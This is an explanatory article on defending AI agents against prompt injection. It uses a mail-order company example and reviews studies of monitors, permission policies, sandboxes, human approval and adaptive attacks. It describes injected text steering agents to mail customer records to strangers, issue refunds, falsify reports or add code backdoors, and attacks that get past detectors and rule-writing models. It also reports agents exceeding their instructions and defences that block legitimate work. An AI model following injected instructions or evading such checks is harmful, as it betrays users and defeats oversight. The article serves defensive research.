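Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test included. Cheaper models, which companies often choose for routine mail, are catching up unevenly. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but was weaker on a Gray Swan benchmark.

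### A second model that reviews actions

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic made the default on most of its paid plans in August 2026, uses models instead of a person to review the agent's work. A detector reads web pages, files and other tool results, and adds a warning if they appear to contain an injection. A second model, the classifier, then compares each risky action with the user's request and allows or blocks the action. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

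The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the tool results because injections arrive in them, and the explanations because a steered agent might use them to justify a bad action. If the employee asked for answers to this morning's mail, the classifier can detect that sending fifty addresses to `eve@attacker.example` doesn't fit the request, and Eve's letter can't change that judgement because the classifier never reads it.

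It also can't catch the false summary, because it doesn't read the complaint. A checker that reads both the complaint and the summary could detect the difference, but the complaint might contain instructions for the checker too. Restricting the checker's output to "match" or "no match", as FIDES restricts answers, wouldn't help if the injected instructions led it to give the wrong answer.

In Anthropic's browser test, attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. They succeeded in 11 scenarios against Opus 5 alone and in none with auto mode. For Claude Mythos 5, the number fell from 71 to none. The title of The Decoder's article, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, claims more than the results support. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, no successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%, at the 95% confidence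 level.

In a second evaluation, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no attack succeeded in 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the reviewer had very few attacks left to stop. The testers had also tuned the attacks on an older Claude model. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, followed 19.03% of the injections without OpenAI's automatic reviewer and 5.83% with it. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

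The classifier is less reliable when an agent exceeds its instructions in an effort to help. In Anthropic's tests at the launch of auto mode, it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends using auto mode in an isolated environment.

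### What a human reviewer needs to see

A person can also approve each risky action, but this helps only if the screen shows what the action will do. An employee learns almost nothing from "Send reply to customer?" Before approving an e-mail, she needs to see the exact recipient, the whole text, any attachments, and whose records they contain. It also helps to show where the address came from, since one found in a stranger's letter deserves more suspicion than one from the customer database.

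Ordinary code should build this screen from the tool call itself, because a steered model could write a reassuring description of a harmful action. The code must also remove invisible characters or make them visible, as in a terminal. For generated code, showing only the command `python chart.py` isn't enough, because any harmful code would be inside the file. Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge a script's contents as well as the command that starts it. Few employees can review a script in the seconds they usually spend on an approval.

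False summaries are hard for people to detect too. To approve a summary properly, the employee has to read the original letter, so the summary saves her very little time.

### Standing approvals and habit

Many programs offer to remember an approval and then accept later actions without showing them to the user. NVIDIA advises against this for actions that break a sandbox's limits, but users often take such shortcuts. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands. Nearly all of these rules allowed either any command or an interpreter such as Python, which can do almost as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

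Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness, and Anthropic also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the program replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

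Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the total to 943, an increase of less than one percentage point.

Anthropic sells the product that did better, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. The commands were also clearly dangerous and weren't designed to fool the classifier, so we can't infer from the figures how either reviewer would do against a disguised attack. Still, the figures make it hard to rely on designs that assume an attentive person, such as the reviewer in Progent's evaluation who always rejected a malicious recipient.

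People check more carefully when they are asked to approve the work as a whole. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must be about quality rather than safety, but users do at least read the plans. The mail-order company would probably get more from its staff by asking them to approve five unusual refunds a day than every reply, and it could leave the routine cases to limits on what the tools can do.

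### How often an attack succeeds and how much it can cost

The case for external controls rests on the size of the loss, while the case for better models and filters rests on how often a loss occurs. Suppose attackers send *N* letters, each succeeds with probability *p*, and a success costs the company at most *m*. The expected loss is then at most

*Npm*

With 1,000 letters, a success rate *p* of 0.2% and a refund cap *m* of 50 euros, the expected loss is 100 euros. If somebody finds a wording that works 90% of the time, it rises to 45,000 euros, unless a daily limit stops the payments first. Training and filters reduce *p*, but it can jump when an attacker learns something new, as it did for the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. The cap *m* changes only when the company changes its tools.

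That makes external controls the better foundation wherever the company can set *m*. If one successful letter could take the entire customer table, a success rate of 0.2% would not be reassuring. But once the tools are as narrow as the work allows, a more resistant model still prevents most of the fraudulent fifty-euro refunds that the rules permit.

No setting determines *m* for false summaries, because the loss depends on what a manager does after reading one. The company can only reduce *p* and check some of the results. Ordinary code can pick 20 of 200 complaints at random for an employee to compare with their summaries. If 20 of the 200 summaries are false, she has an almost 90% chance of finding at least one, but if only one is false, her chance of finding it is 10%.

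## Do external controls hold against an attacker who knows them?

A refund cap limits the company's loss only if an attacker can't get round the check that enforces it. Advocates of external controls think an attacker can't, because a monitor that compares a recipient with a list never reads the letter, so no wording in the letter can change the result. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) argues this for a policy that the developer fixes before the agent reads any injection. If the policy is sound, an attacker who knows it can at most steer the agent among the actions the policy allows.

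Narisetty and colleagues find the reasoning plausible but the evidence thin. Developers tested CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and similar systems mostly on fixed sets of attacks that predated the defences. Nasr and colleagues showed that such tests had badly overstated how well filters and specially trained models worked. Narisetty and colleagues argue that a low attack success rate on a fixed set shows only that a defence resists the attacks in that set. They have no result showing that external controls would fail as the filters and trained models did.

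A fixed rule is also only part of most systems. An attacker who can't persuade the monitor can still write an address that the monitor and the mail program interpret differently. If a model writes or widens the rules, the attacker can try to persuade that model. They can also try to get their text labelled as trusted, try to persuade the employee who approves exceptions, or do whatever harm the permitted actions allow. Existing tests cover some of these routes much better than others.

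### Progent against one hand-written attack

Shi and colleagues' own adaptive attacks on Progent succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues independently repeated these attacks with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that both acted as the agent and wrote Progent's rules. They paired the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments with every attacker goal and ran each pairing three times.

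The attack targeted the only part of Progent that isn't deterministic, the model that updates the rules during a task. The injected text presented the malicious action as a harmless, necessary step that had already been approved, to persuade the model to add it to the permitted calls.

| Environment | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
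| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

On average, the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its gentler wording, meant for the model that writes the rules, also made the agent less likely to follow the attack's instructions. If so, the 2.6% partly reflects a weak attack.

The workspace row can't be used to judge Progent, because the agent ignored the injections there even without a defence. The traces show that the injections did reach the agent, but its tasks there were mostly to read and summarise. Leaving that row out raises the averages to about 39%, 6% and 4%.

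Narisetty and colleagues tested only one small model with one attack template. They did not run an automated search for better wordings or try an attack that uses only tools the policy already permits. They also work for a security vendor, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. They say only that their result is "consistent with" the idea that external controls are a harder target. The experiment does show that the most obvious attack on Progent's rule-writing model does not easily succeed.

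### An automated attacker against ten defences

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests ten defences against a more persistent attacker. A language model writes an injection and plants it in something the agent will read, such as a bill. It then receives only the number of the agent's tasks that the injection hijacked, proposes a likely reason for the failures, and revises the injection. After six rounds, it keeps the best version. The attacker doesn't know which defence the agent uses, but does know how the main families of defence work.

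On GPT-4o-mini, this raised the success rate against the detector PIGuard from 0% to 28.0%, and against DataFilter, a model that deletes injected instructions, from 12.6% to 33.4%. The rate against Progent barely changed, at 7.7%. DRIFT plans a sequence of tool calls from the user's request and then has a model judge departures from the plan. The rate against it rose from 2.6% to 6.4%, and also more than doubled on the two other models in the main comparison.

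DRIFT's rates are still low, but the attacker probably succeeded more often because a model takes part in DRIFT's decisions. CaMeL and ROPE don't have this weakness because they check where a call's arguments came from, and rewording an injection doesn't change its origin. Ma and colleagues therefore regard both as immune to rewording as long as their policies are correct.

The experiments in *Only What You've Signed up For* fit this explanation. They used diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in several steps instead of writing one token after another. No adaptive attack succeeded when the policy was fixed in advance. When a language model selected the policy, attacks succeeded in around 10% of the banking scenarios and in none of the other three environments.

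The policy also seems to matter more than the separation of models. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that when CaMeL was rerun on the model MiMo-v2.5 with its policy checks switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. According to the survey *SoK* (2026), data flows that CaMeL permits individually may still be harmful in combination.

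Attacks succeed much more often when the user's request leaves more decisions to outside text. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" leaves nothing open. "Pay the bill in this file" lets whoever wrote the file set the amount and the payee, and "do everything on my to-do list" lets the list's author choose the action too. Under adaptive attack on GPT-4o-mini, Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard failed in 17.3% of cases with fully specified requests and 54.2% of cases where the request left the action open. An injection in a to-do list can look like another item the agent is supposed to read, rather than an instruction to an AI.

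Progent, DRIFT and ROPE stayed at or below 11% for every kind of request. Progent and DRIFT did so partly by permitting only read-only tools for many open-ended requests. This restriction stops the agent from sending anything, whether the instruction comes from an attacker or a legitimate to-do list. The AgentDojo figures for open-ended requests come from only four user tasks and 24 attack cases.

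These numbers may slightly overstate how well the external controls hold. To save money, Ma and colleagues let the attacker practise against versions of Progent and DRIFT that used a cheaper model than the final test did. An attacker who practised against the final configuration might do better.

Most of the models were also small or old. The study included one frontier model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but tested it only without a defence and with PIGuard. With PIGuard, the adaptive attack raised the success rate from 0% to 8.2%. No published adaptive test appears to cover an external monitor around a current leading model.

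### Careless and careful checks

An attacker who knows the rules may look for a mistake in the code that applies them. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, measured how much the quality of that code matters. They wrote 13 tasks for an agent with 12 tools. Five tools read things such as e-mail and web pages, and seven take actions such as sending mail, deleting files or changing a setting on industrial equipment. A separate program checked each action's effects against what the user's request had authorised, without relying on any of the defences.

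The attacks varied the arguments of tool calls in ways familiar to web developers, including extra recipients, addresses with the same ending as a permitted one, paths that lead out of a folder and additional shell commands. Thirty-three of the variants would have done something the user hadn't authorised. Aljumaily and colleagues ran them through four monitors.

| Monitor | What it checks | Harmful variants admitted, of 33 |
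|---|---|---|
| Tool allow-list | The name of the tool | 27 |
| Naive argument checks | The arguments, with simple comparisons | 18 |
| Hardened argument checks | The arguments, with protection against known tricks | 6 |
| Task-bound capabilities | Whether this task needs this exact action, plus a rule about confidential data | 1 |

The mail-order company's four versions of `send_mail` follow much the same order, from a list of tools to functions that can reach only one customer. The counts come from running the monitors' code, so they don't depend on assumptions about any model. But the test's design partly guarantees the score for task-bound capabilities, because that monitor and the judging program used the same list of permitted actions. A real company would have to write its own list and would get some of it wrong.

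Testing with fixed attacks can fail to reveal any difference between a naive check and a hardened one. When real models followed injections whose arguments didn't vary, the two kinds of check performed about equally. In a simulation, an attacker who varied the arguments and had up to 25 attempts got past the naive checks in 84.6% of campaigns and past the hardened ones in 30.8%. The simulation assumed how readily the model would obey injections, but used the same assumption for both kinds of check. The company should therefore test its address check with awkward addresses as well as persuasive letters.

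### Two real models behind the monitors

Aljumaily and colleagues also ran the tasks with two real open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. They tested each defence in 156 attack episodes per model. The table separates what the 7B model attempted from what the defence allowed.

| Defence | 7B model proposed the attacker's call | Attack succeeded, 7B | Attack succeeded, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 86% | 66% |
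| Warning in the prompt | 55% | 55% | 65% |
| Warning and marking of untrusted text | 42% | 40% | 42% |
| Marking and a detector | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Tool allow-list | 88% | 67% | 42% |
| Naive argument checks | 81% | 21% | 10% |
| Hardened argument checks | 81% | 22% | 9% |
| Task-bound capabilities | 84% | 8% | 1% |
| Task-bound capabilities, marking and a detector | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the strongest monitor in place, the larger model proposed the call the attacker wanted in 84% of episodes, but only 8% of the attacks succeeded.

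The 8% represents 12 of 156 episodes, all from a single task. In that task, the agent had permission to write a report on pressure readings, and the injection made it write a false one. Each of the 13 tasks had 12 episodes, so the larger model must have falsified the report every time. The smaller model did so twice, so the success rate of attacks that the monitor allowed depended on the model. The true success rate may be somewhat higher, because the judging program counted a report as false only if it contained the attacker's exact phrase.

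The detector did much better than Aljumaily and colleagues had expected. Their simulations assumed that filters and warnings become less effective as an attacker keeps trying, so every such defence reached 100% failure. With the real 7B model, marking and a detector together stopped every attack, and the estimated success rate was zero even for an attacker with ten attempts and the best available wording. With the smaller model, the estimated rate for the same attacker was 38%. The assumption was more accurate for a warning in the prompt alone, which failed 85% of the time on the larger model and 91% on the smaller one after ten attempts.

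This doesn't overturn Nasr and colleagues' results on detectors, because the attack wordings were fixed and not optimised against this detector. PIGuard also had a perfect record on GPT-4o-mini until an attacker adapted to it. But the last row of the table is a good argument for using both kinds of defence, because the detector caught the injection behind the false report, which the monitor could not have stopped.

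Both models are small and much less capable than current ones, so the rates are weak evidence of how a leading model would behave. The monitor's list of permitted actions would stay the same whichever model the company used.

### Simulated reviewers and missing rules

Aljumaily and colleagues studied human approval and incomplete policies only in simulation. They assumed a model that always obeys the attacker and a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful requests at first but gets worse as requests accumulate. They rated harm from 0 to 10 depending on the tool, and counted 8 or above as severe.

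In this simulation, when a reviewer worked without a monitor, the attacker kept asking until the reviewer missed something, and a severe action went through in every episode. Even a reviewer who never tired failed in 92.6% of episodes because, as with a filter, the attacker could try without limit. An approval budget, which automatically refuses further requests in the same episode once it is used up, cut the rate of severe actions to 37.4% with a budget of two requests and 17.3% with a budget of one.

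The strongest monitor allowed no severe actions even without a reviewer, so asking a person to approve only severe actions added nothing. Reviewing lesser actions after the agent had read untrusted text cut the average harm from 0.69 to 0.26.

Missing rules increased harm more than a tired reviewer did. When each rule had an 80% chance of being in the policy, average harm with the strongest monitor rose from 0.69 to 1.62, and at 60% it rose to 3.21. Adding a reviewer reduced these averages to 0.80 and 2.17.

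The exact values depend on invented parameters, and the harm scale can understate the harm of a false report. It scores writing any file as 3 out of 10, whatever the file contains, but a report that calls dangerous pressure normal could easily be the worst outcome on the list. The simulation is more useful for deciding how to arrange the layers. If the mail-order company asks an employee to approve unusual refunds, it should also cap how many requests one letter can generate.

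### A policy gate on a live machine

Most of these experiments use simulated offices, but in *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran the agent program OpenClaw on a real virtual machine, with test accounts for e-mail and chat and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. They sent it 169 attacks through seven channels. The attacks' goals included stealing wallet details, switching off the firewall and forwarding a summary of private mail.

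Without an added defence, the attack success rate ranged from 10.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 15 attacks through group chats worked on all five models. OpenClaw passed messages from group members to the model under the same label as the user's own, so a stranger in the chat could give the model instructions. A system of provenance labels that relied on this label would also have treated the stranger's messages as the user's.

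The added defence has two layers. The first searches incoming text for patterns typical of injections, and the second checks each tool call against fixed rules and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. Besides the standard rules, Zhao and colleagues wrote seven for this machine, covering, for example, access to the wallet's recovery details. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the number of successful attacks fell from 46 to zero. During ordinary work, the second layer sent 8 of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one.

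Zhao and colleagues designed the rules for the kinds of attack in their own benchmark, tested the defence on only one model and didn't let the attacker adapt. In the zero figure, an attack also counts as stopped if the gate referred it to a person. Most of Anthropic's hired testers let a dangerous command through, so some of the referred attacks might succeed with a real reviewer. The result does show that a few rules written by people who know the machine can stop many attacks, at least when the attacker hasn't studied the rules.

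### Harm within the permitted actions

Attacks like the false pressure report also got past the strongest monitor in 23.1% of episodes in the simulation of a fully obedient model. Aljumaily and colleagues found that these attacks put false content in a report the agent was allowed to write, or a malicious link in an e-mail it was allowed to send. Checking the tool-call arguments more carefully wouldn't help, because the arguments were acceptable.

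*The LLMbda Calculus* finds that some attacks similarly get through in systems that track where data came from. In its example, a user tells the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, but an attacker has added an instruction to make a payment. Because the user told the agent to follow the file, a check that enforces the user's wishes will also allow the attacker's payment. Four independently built systems run into such cases, which the paper interprets as a limit of the whole approach.

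Suppose the mail-order company's assistant reads a supplier's product description to answer Ann's question, and the description contains a hidden instruction to send customers to a page that steals card numbers. The reply goes to Ann and contains only her own data, so the two functions created for her ticket permit it. The company's list of permitted sites can stop the link, as long as the program also removes addresses written as plain text, which many mail programs turn into links. But the false reply could instead give Ann a telephone number or wrongly tell her that a charger is safe to use with her device, and ordinary code can recognise an unknown web address much more easily than bad advice.

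*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that better models would catch what the monitor can't. The paper compares two kinds of injection on seven models, none of which had an external defence. The first kind is an instruction to do something unrelated to the user's task, such as changing a password. The second is an instruction to do a slightly wrong version of what the user wanted. If the user is setting up a regular payment of 50, for example, the injected instruction is to pay 51, or to pay the right amount on the wrong day.

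With three different injections per case on AgentDojo, the unrelated requests succeeded in 1.5% to 5.9% of cases, depending on the model, and the slightly wrong ones in 7.5% to 32.4%. The two rates were 1.5% and 7.5% for Claude Opus 5, and 2.3% and 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast if some of the slightly wrong calls failed, because the test for slightly wrong actions checked only whether the agent made the call, while the test for unrelated actions checked the call's effects.

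The gap also appears in language tasks such as answering questions and summarising, where another model judged both kinds of attack. Across those tasks, the rate rose from 2.4% to 19.2% for Claude Opus 5 and from 0.4% to 33.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge agreed with human reviewers in over 90% of the cases they checked, so judging errors are unlikely to explain such a large difference. Gong and colleagues fixed their injections in advance, so an adaptive attacker might do even better.

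Current models are least resistant to the same attacks that a monitor is least able to stop. A low attack success rate on a standard benchmark is poor evidence that a model will resist attempts to make it produce a false summary, because most of the benchmark's attacks aim for something much more conspicuous.

Developers can still turn some of these cases into ones that a monitor can check. If the user names the amount, the program can fix it at 50 before the agent reads anything. If the agent has to look it up, ordinary code can take it from the bank's amount field and ignore the subject line, where a stranger can write anything. As with refunds, this needs a trusted record, so it can't be used to check whether Ann's complaint was furious, which the customer database doesn't record.

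### Five attacks against each control

The table shows how each control, used alone and configured as in the company's examples, performs against five attacks on the mail-order assistant. "Stopped" means the attack fails unless the control contains a mistake, and "limited" means the attack succeeds less often or does less damage.

| Control | Script hidden in a reply that an employee previews | Chart script that tries to send private files out | Fifty customers' records mailed to a stranger | Refund for a parcel that arrived | Furious complaint summarised as praise |
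|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output validation and encoding | Stopped: the browser shows the tags as text | Not stopped: the script is valid Python | Not stopped: the address and the text are well formed | Limited: the schema caps the amount | Not stopped: false text is still valid text |
| Sandbox | Not stopped: the script runs in the employee's browser | Stopped: there are no private files inside and no network | Not stopped: the mail tool runs outside the sandbox | Not stopped: the refund tool runs outside it too | Not stopped: the summary involves no code |
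| Functions made for one ticket | Not stopped: a reply may contain any text | Not stopped: the script doesn't use these functions | Stopped: they accept no other customer or recipient | Limited: they reach only the sender's own orders | Not stopped: summarising is the permitted task |
| Rate and size limits | Not stopped: one script is enough | Not stopped: the theft takes seconds | Limited: they cap records and messages | Limited: they allow ten refunds a day | Not stopped: one false summary can mislead a manager |
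| Provenance labels | Not stopped: a reply may include text from the customer's letter | Limited: they can keep strangers' text away from the model that writes the script | Stopped: only staff may read a table of several customers | Stopped, if the policy accepts only the carrier's record as a reason | Not stopped: the label is right and the text is wrong |
| Trained models, filters and human approval | Limited: the model may ignore the injection | Limited: a reviewer may notice what the script opens | Limited: the recipient looks out of place | Limited: an employee can check with the carrier | Limited: an employee who reads the complaint will notice |

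The entries are correct only if nothing bypasses the control. Without the sandbox, for example, a chart script that found the mail password could send the fifty records itself, and the functions made for Ann's ticket wouldn't stop it.

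## How much useful work do the controls cost?

A low attack success rate means little unless the agent still finishes its work, since switching the agent off would also stop every attack. Critics say strict controls block the open-ended jobs that companies buy agents to do. If an employee could list every step and permission in advance, an ordinary program could do most of the job. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences in *AgentDyn* and concluded that almost all of them either let through too many attacks or block too much legitimate work for real use.

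Defenders of strict controls reply that most jobs need little authority. Answering Ann requires two functions, and drawing a chart requires one file and no network access. A fixed boundary can even save work, because an agent that can do little harm inside it doesn't have to keep asking for permission.

The two sides mostly have different tasks in mind. What matters is how much of the plan depends on text that a stranger wrote.

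### A bug report that the agent has to read

Suppose the mail-order company publishes the code that calculates its delivery dates, and a stranger reports that orders placed just after midnight get the wrong date. A programmer tells a coding agent to fix the bug. She doesn't say which file to change or how, so the agent has to read the report before it can plan the repair. The report may also contain a hidden instruction to add a backdoor, a concealed way into the company's system.

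A plan fixed beforehand, as in CaMeL, therefore doesn't work here. Storing the report in a variable doesn't help either, because the model that edits the code can't read the variable's contents.

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested this extreme case on 232 real bug reports from open-source projects. An agent that could edit the code but received no information from the reports fixed none of the bugs. An unprotected agent on the same model, GPT-5.2, fixed 61.2% of them but also carried out 97.0% of the attacks the researchers had added to the reports.

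A sandbox prevents much less useful work here, but it offers different protection. In a sandbox with no network access, the agent can read the whole report, and an injection can't make it send the programmer's login keys to anyone. The injection can still make the agent add a backdoor to the repaired code, because the agent's job is to write code, and the backdoor leaves the sandbox with the repair.

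### Tasks that change along the way

Li and colleagues count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan during the work. On those six, according to *DRIFT* (2025), CaMeL's completion rate was zero and DRIFT's was 17.8%, slightly below an unprotected agent's. A defence can therefore fail all six tasks and lose at most about six percentage points of its AgentDojo score.

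AgentDyn has 60 tasks in online shopping, code management and daily life, and 560 attack cases. The average task takes about seven steps, twice as many as in AgentDojo. Every task requires the agent to adapt its plan and includes at least one legitimate instruction from a third party. When the agent tries to pay, for example, the shop may reply that it has e-mailed a one-time code, which the agent must fetch from the inbox. If a defence makes the agent ignore all instructions in tool results, the agent can't complete the purchase.

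The table shows how many of the 60 tasks agents completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 31 | 36 |
| DRIFT | 18 | 22 | 20 |
| Progent | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 32 tasks the GPT-4o agent could complete without a defence, it failed 28 with Progent and 14 with DRIFT. Both defences kept the attack success rate at or below 3.1% on these three models, compared with 11.9% to 37.8% without a defence. CaMeL's rate was zero, but the agent completed no tasks with it, so it was unlikely to complete the attacker's.

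CaMeL failed because its program couldn't change. DRIFT can approve some departures from its initial plan but still depends heavily on it. Progent had to choose permissions from 27 to 39 tools, depending on the environment, and often chose unsuitable ones. These mistakes accumulated over long tasks until the policy blocked almost every useful tool. On AgentDojo, which has about 20 tools and shorter tasks, Progent's agents completed about as much work as unprotected ones.

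AgentDyn shares three authors with DRIFT, which did best of these three systems. The three don't seem to have favoured their own work, though, because they also helped build the detector PIGuard, and agents using it completed only six or seven tasks on these models.

CaMeL's score of zero may partly reflect how the test was set up. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own tests on AgentDyn because it needs extensive policies for each group of tools. They classify 18 of the 60 requests as fully specified by the user. These should suit CaMeL better, though even a fully specified purchase can stall when it requires a one-time code. Li and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation. If an employee could have approved exceptions, the agents might have completed more tasks, but approving them would have taken some of her time.

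Meta-SecAlign, the model trained to ignore injections, completed 33 tasks, and 9.0% of attacks on it succeeded. It preserved far more work than Progent or CaMeL, and Li and colleagues suggest that training may therefore be the more practical defence. But their attacks used a fixed template. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded against the same model 96% of the time, so Meta-SecAlign gives no assurance against an attacker who keeps trying.

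### Passing on only numbers and choices

A system can recover lost work by letting a little information out of the untrusted text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2026) keeps Willison's split between a quarantined agent that reads the text and a privileged agent that acts. The quarantined agent may pass on whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, but no free text.

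An attacker can't use a line number to instruct the privileged agent to add a backdoor. The design allows several values to be passed together but limits the length of lists, because a long list of numbers could encode a message. The restricted answers in FIDES use the same idea.

For a bug report, the process has four steps:

1. The quarantined agent reads the report, explores a copy of the code and fills in a form. The form gives the type of bug, chosen from a list of about fifty, the expected size of the repair, and the suspicious passages of code, each identified by a file number and line numbers.
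2. A planning agent, which never sees the report, uses the form and a clean copy of the code to write three possible repair plans.
3. A judging model, which has read the report, compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
4. The privileged agent repairs another clean copy, using the form and the chosen plan.

An injection can make the judge pick the worst of the available plans, but it can't add a new one. This protection assumes that the code contains no planted text, since the planning and privileged agents both read the code.

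Jacob and colleagues tried the method on three jobs. No attack succeeded with the restricted types in place.

| Job | Model | Completed without the defence | Completed with it | Attacks that succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a product online | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% |
| Arranging a meeting by e-mail | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% |
| Fixing a bug | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% |

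The shopping agent needs only two scores from each customer review, both from 0 to 10, for how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. The meeting agent needs only times from a fixed set of slots. A bug report often explains the problem in words or includes an example that triggers it, and the form can't include either. The protected bug-fixing agent fixed about a third fewer bugs than the unprotected one.

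The zero attack rate follows from the design, so it is stronger evidence than a zero from a fixed list of attacks. But the design protects only against injected instructions. A false report can still send the agent to the wrong file, and enough false reviews can lead it to choose a bad product. Someone also has to design the form for each job. Jacob and colleagues set aside 52 bug reports for development and needed considerable testing before they settled on a form.

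### Short hints under a size limit

Twin Agent, by a team that includes several of the same researchers, allows a little free text. An Explore Agent reads everything, including the stranger's text, but can't carry out privileged actions. A Safe Agent carries out the actions without ever seeing that text. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a short hint about what to do next.

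For the delivery-date bug, the hint might be "The date uses UTC, not local time; check cutoff() in dates.py". The Safe Agent can already read the code, so the hint only needs to supply what the agent is missing. Hu and colleagues limited hints to 100 characters for bug fixing and 200 for AgentDojo. A detector also checks each hint, and the Safe Agent's prompt says to treat hints as information, not commands.

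The design was tested on bug reports with added attacks (SWE-bench-injected), on AgentDojo, and on 60 customer-management and finance tasks from the DecodingTrust-Agent benchmark.

| Test and model | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, Twin Agent | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, Twin Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-injected, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
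| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 3.3% |

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 30.9% of tasks with the same model, or about 35% with its usual number of retries. Twin Agent's average doesn't show that completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7% on Slack tasks while it rose on travel and banking tasks.

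Twin Agent did not reduce the number of bugs fixed, whereas restricted types had reduced it by about a third. The two experiments used different sets of bugs and different agents, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. Twin Agent offers a weaker kind of protection, however, because a hint of 100 characters can contain an instruction. It relies on current models being hard to steer with short texts that also get past the detector. Hu and colleagues state that it offers no formal guarantee.

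They also attacked it using knowledge of its design. They used an automated search to look for hints that would make the Safe Agent delete a file or write a secret code to one. They then added text to each bug report telling the Explore Agent to copy such a hint. In a separate test, the Explore Agent followed this instruction every time. At least one malicious hint got past the detector in 57 of the 232 full runs, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 runs (4.7%).

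When Hu and colleagues repeated those 11 runs five times each, no attack succeeded, which suggests that chance decided which runs failed. A stranger who can keep filing reports might therefore still succeed eventually. The search optimised each hint for a single step because optimising over whole jobs cost too much, so an attacker with a larger budget might do better.

Raising the limit on hint length led to more bug fixes and more successful attacks. With a limit of 100 characters or fewer, the design cost about twice as much per bug as the unprotected agent.

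### Delay and early refusals

Wang and colleagues compared eight defences on security, usefulness and delay, running all of them on GPT-4o-mini. Their benchmark, AgentPI, consists of tasks in which the next action depends on something the agent reads, such as "if the forecast says rain, cancel the booking" or "follow the instructions in this file". The table gives time and token use for five of the defences, as a percentage of the unprotected agent's.

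| Defence | How it works | Time | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 105% | 107% | 102% |
| Tool filter | Selects the permitted tools at the start | 84% | 77% | 92% |
| Progent | Checks each call against rules for the task | 79% | 104% | 111% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request | 192% | 213% | 155% |
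| Task Shield | Has a model check that each action serves the request | 311% | 178% | 274% |

Wang and colleagues attribute Progent's apparent speed to early refusals, which end the work sooner. Agents using Progent completed less than 30% of the tasks. A company that measured only speed and blocked attacks would miss this low completion rate and consider the result excellent.

Progent and MELON almost eliminated attacks that switched to an unauthorised tool. Neither did much against attacks that changed an argument, a condition or a calculation, because the resulting call used a permitted tool. Prompt changes such as sandwiching barely affected usefulness but added little security. No defence tested combined strong security with useful work and a short delay.

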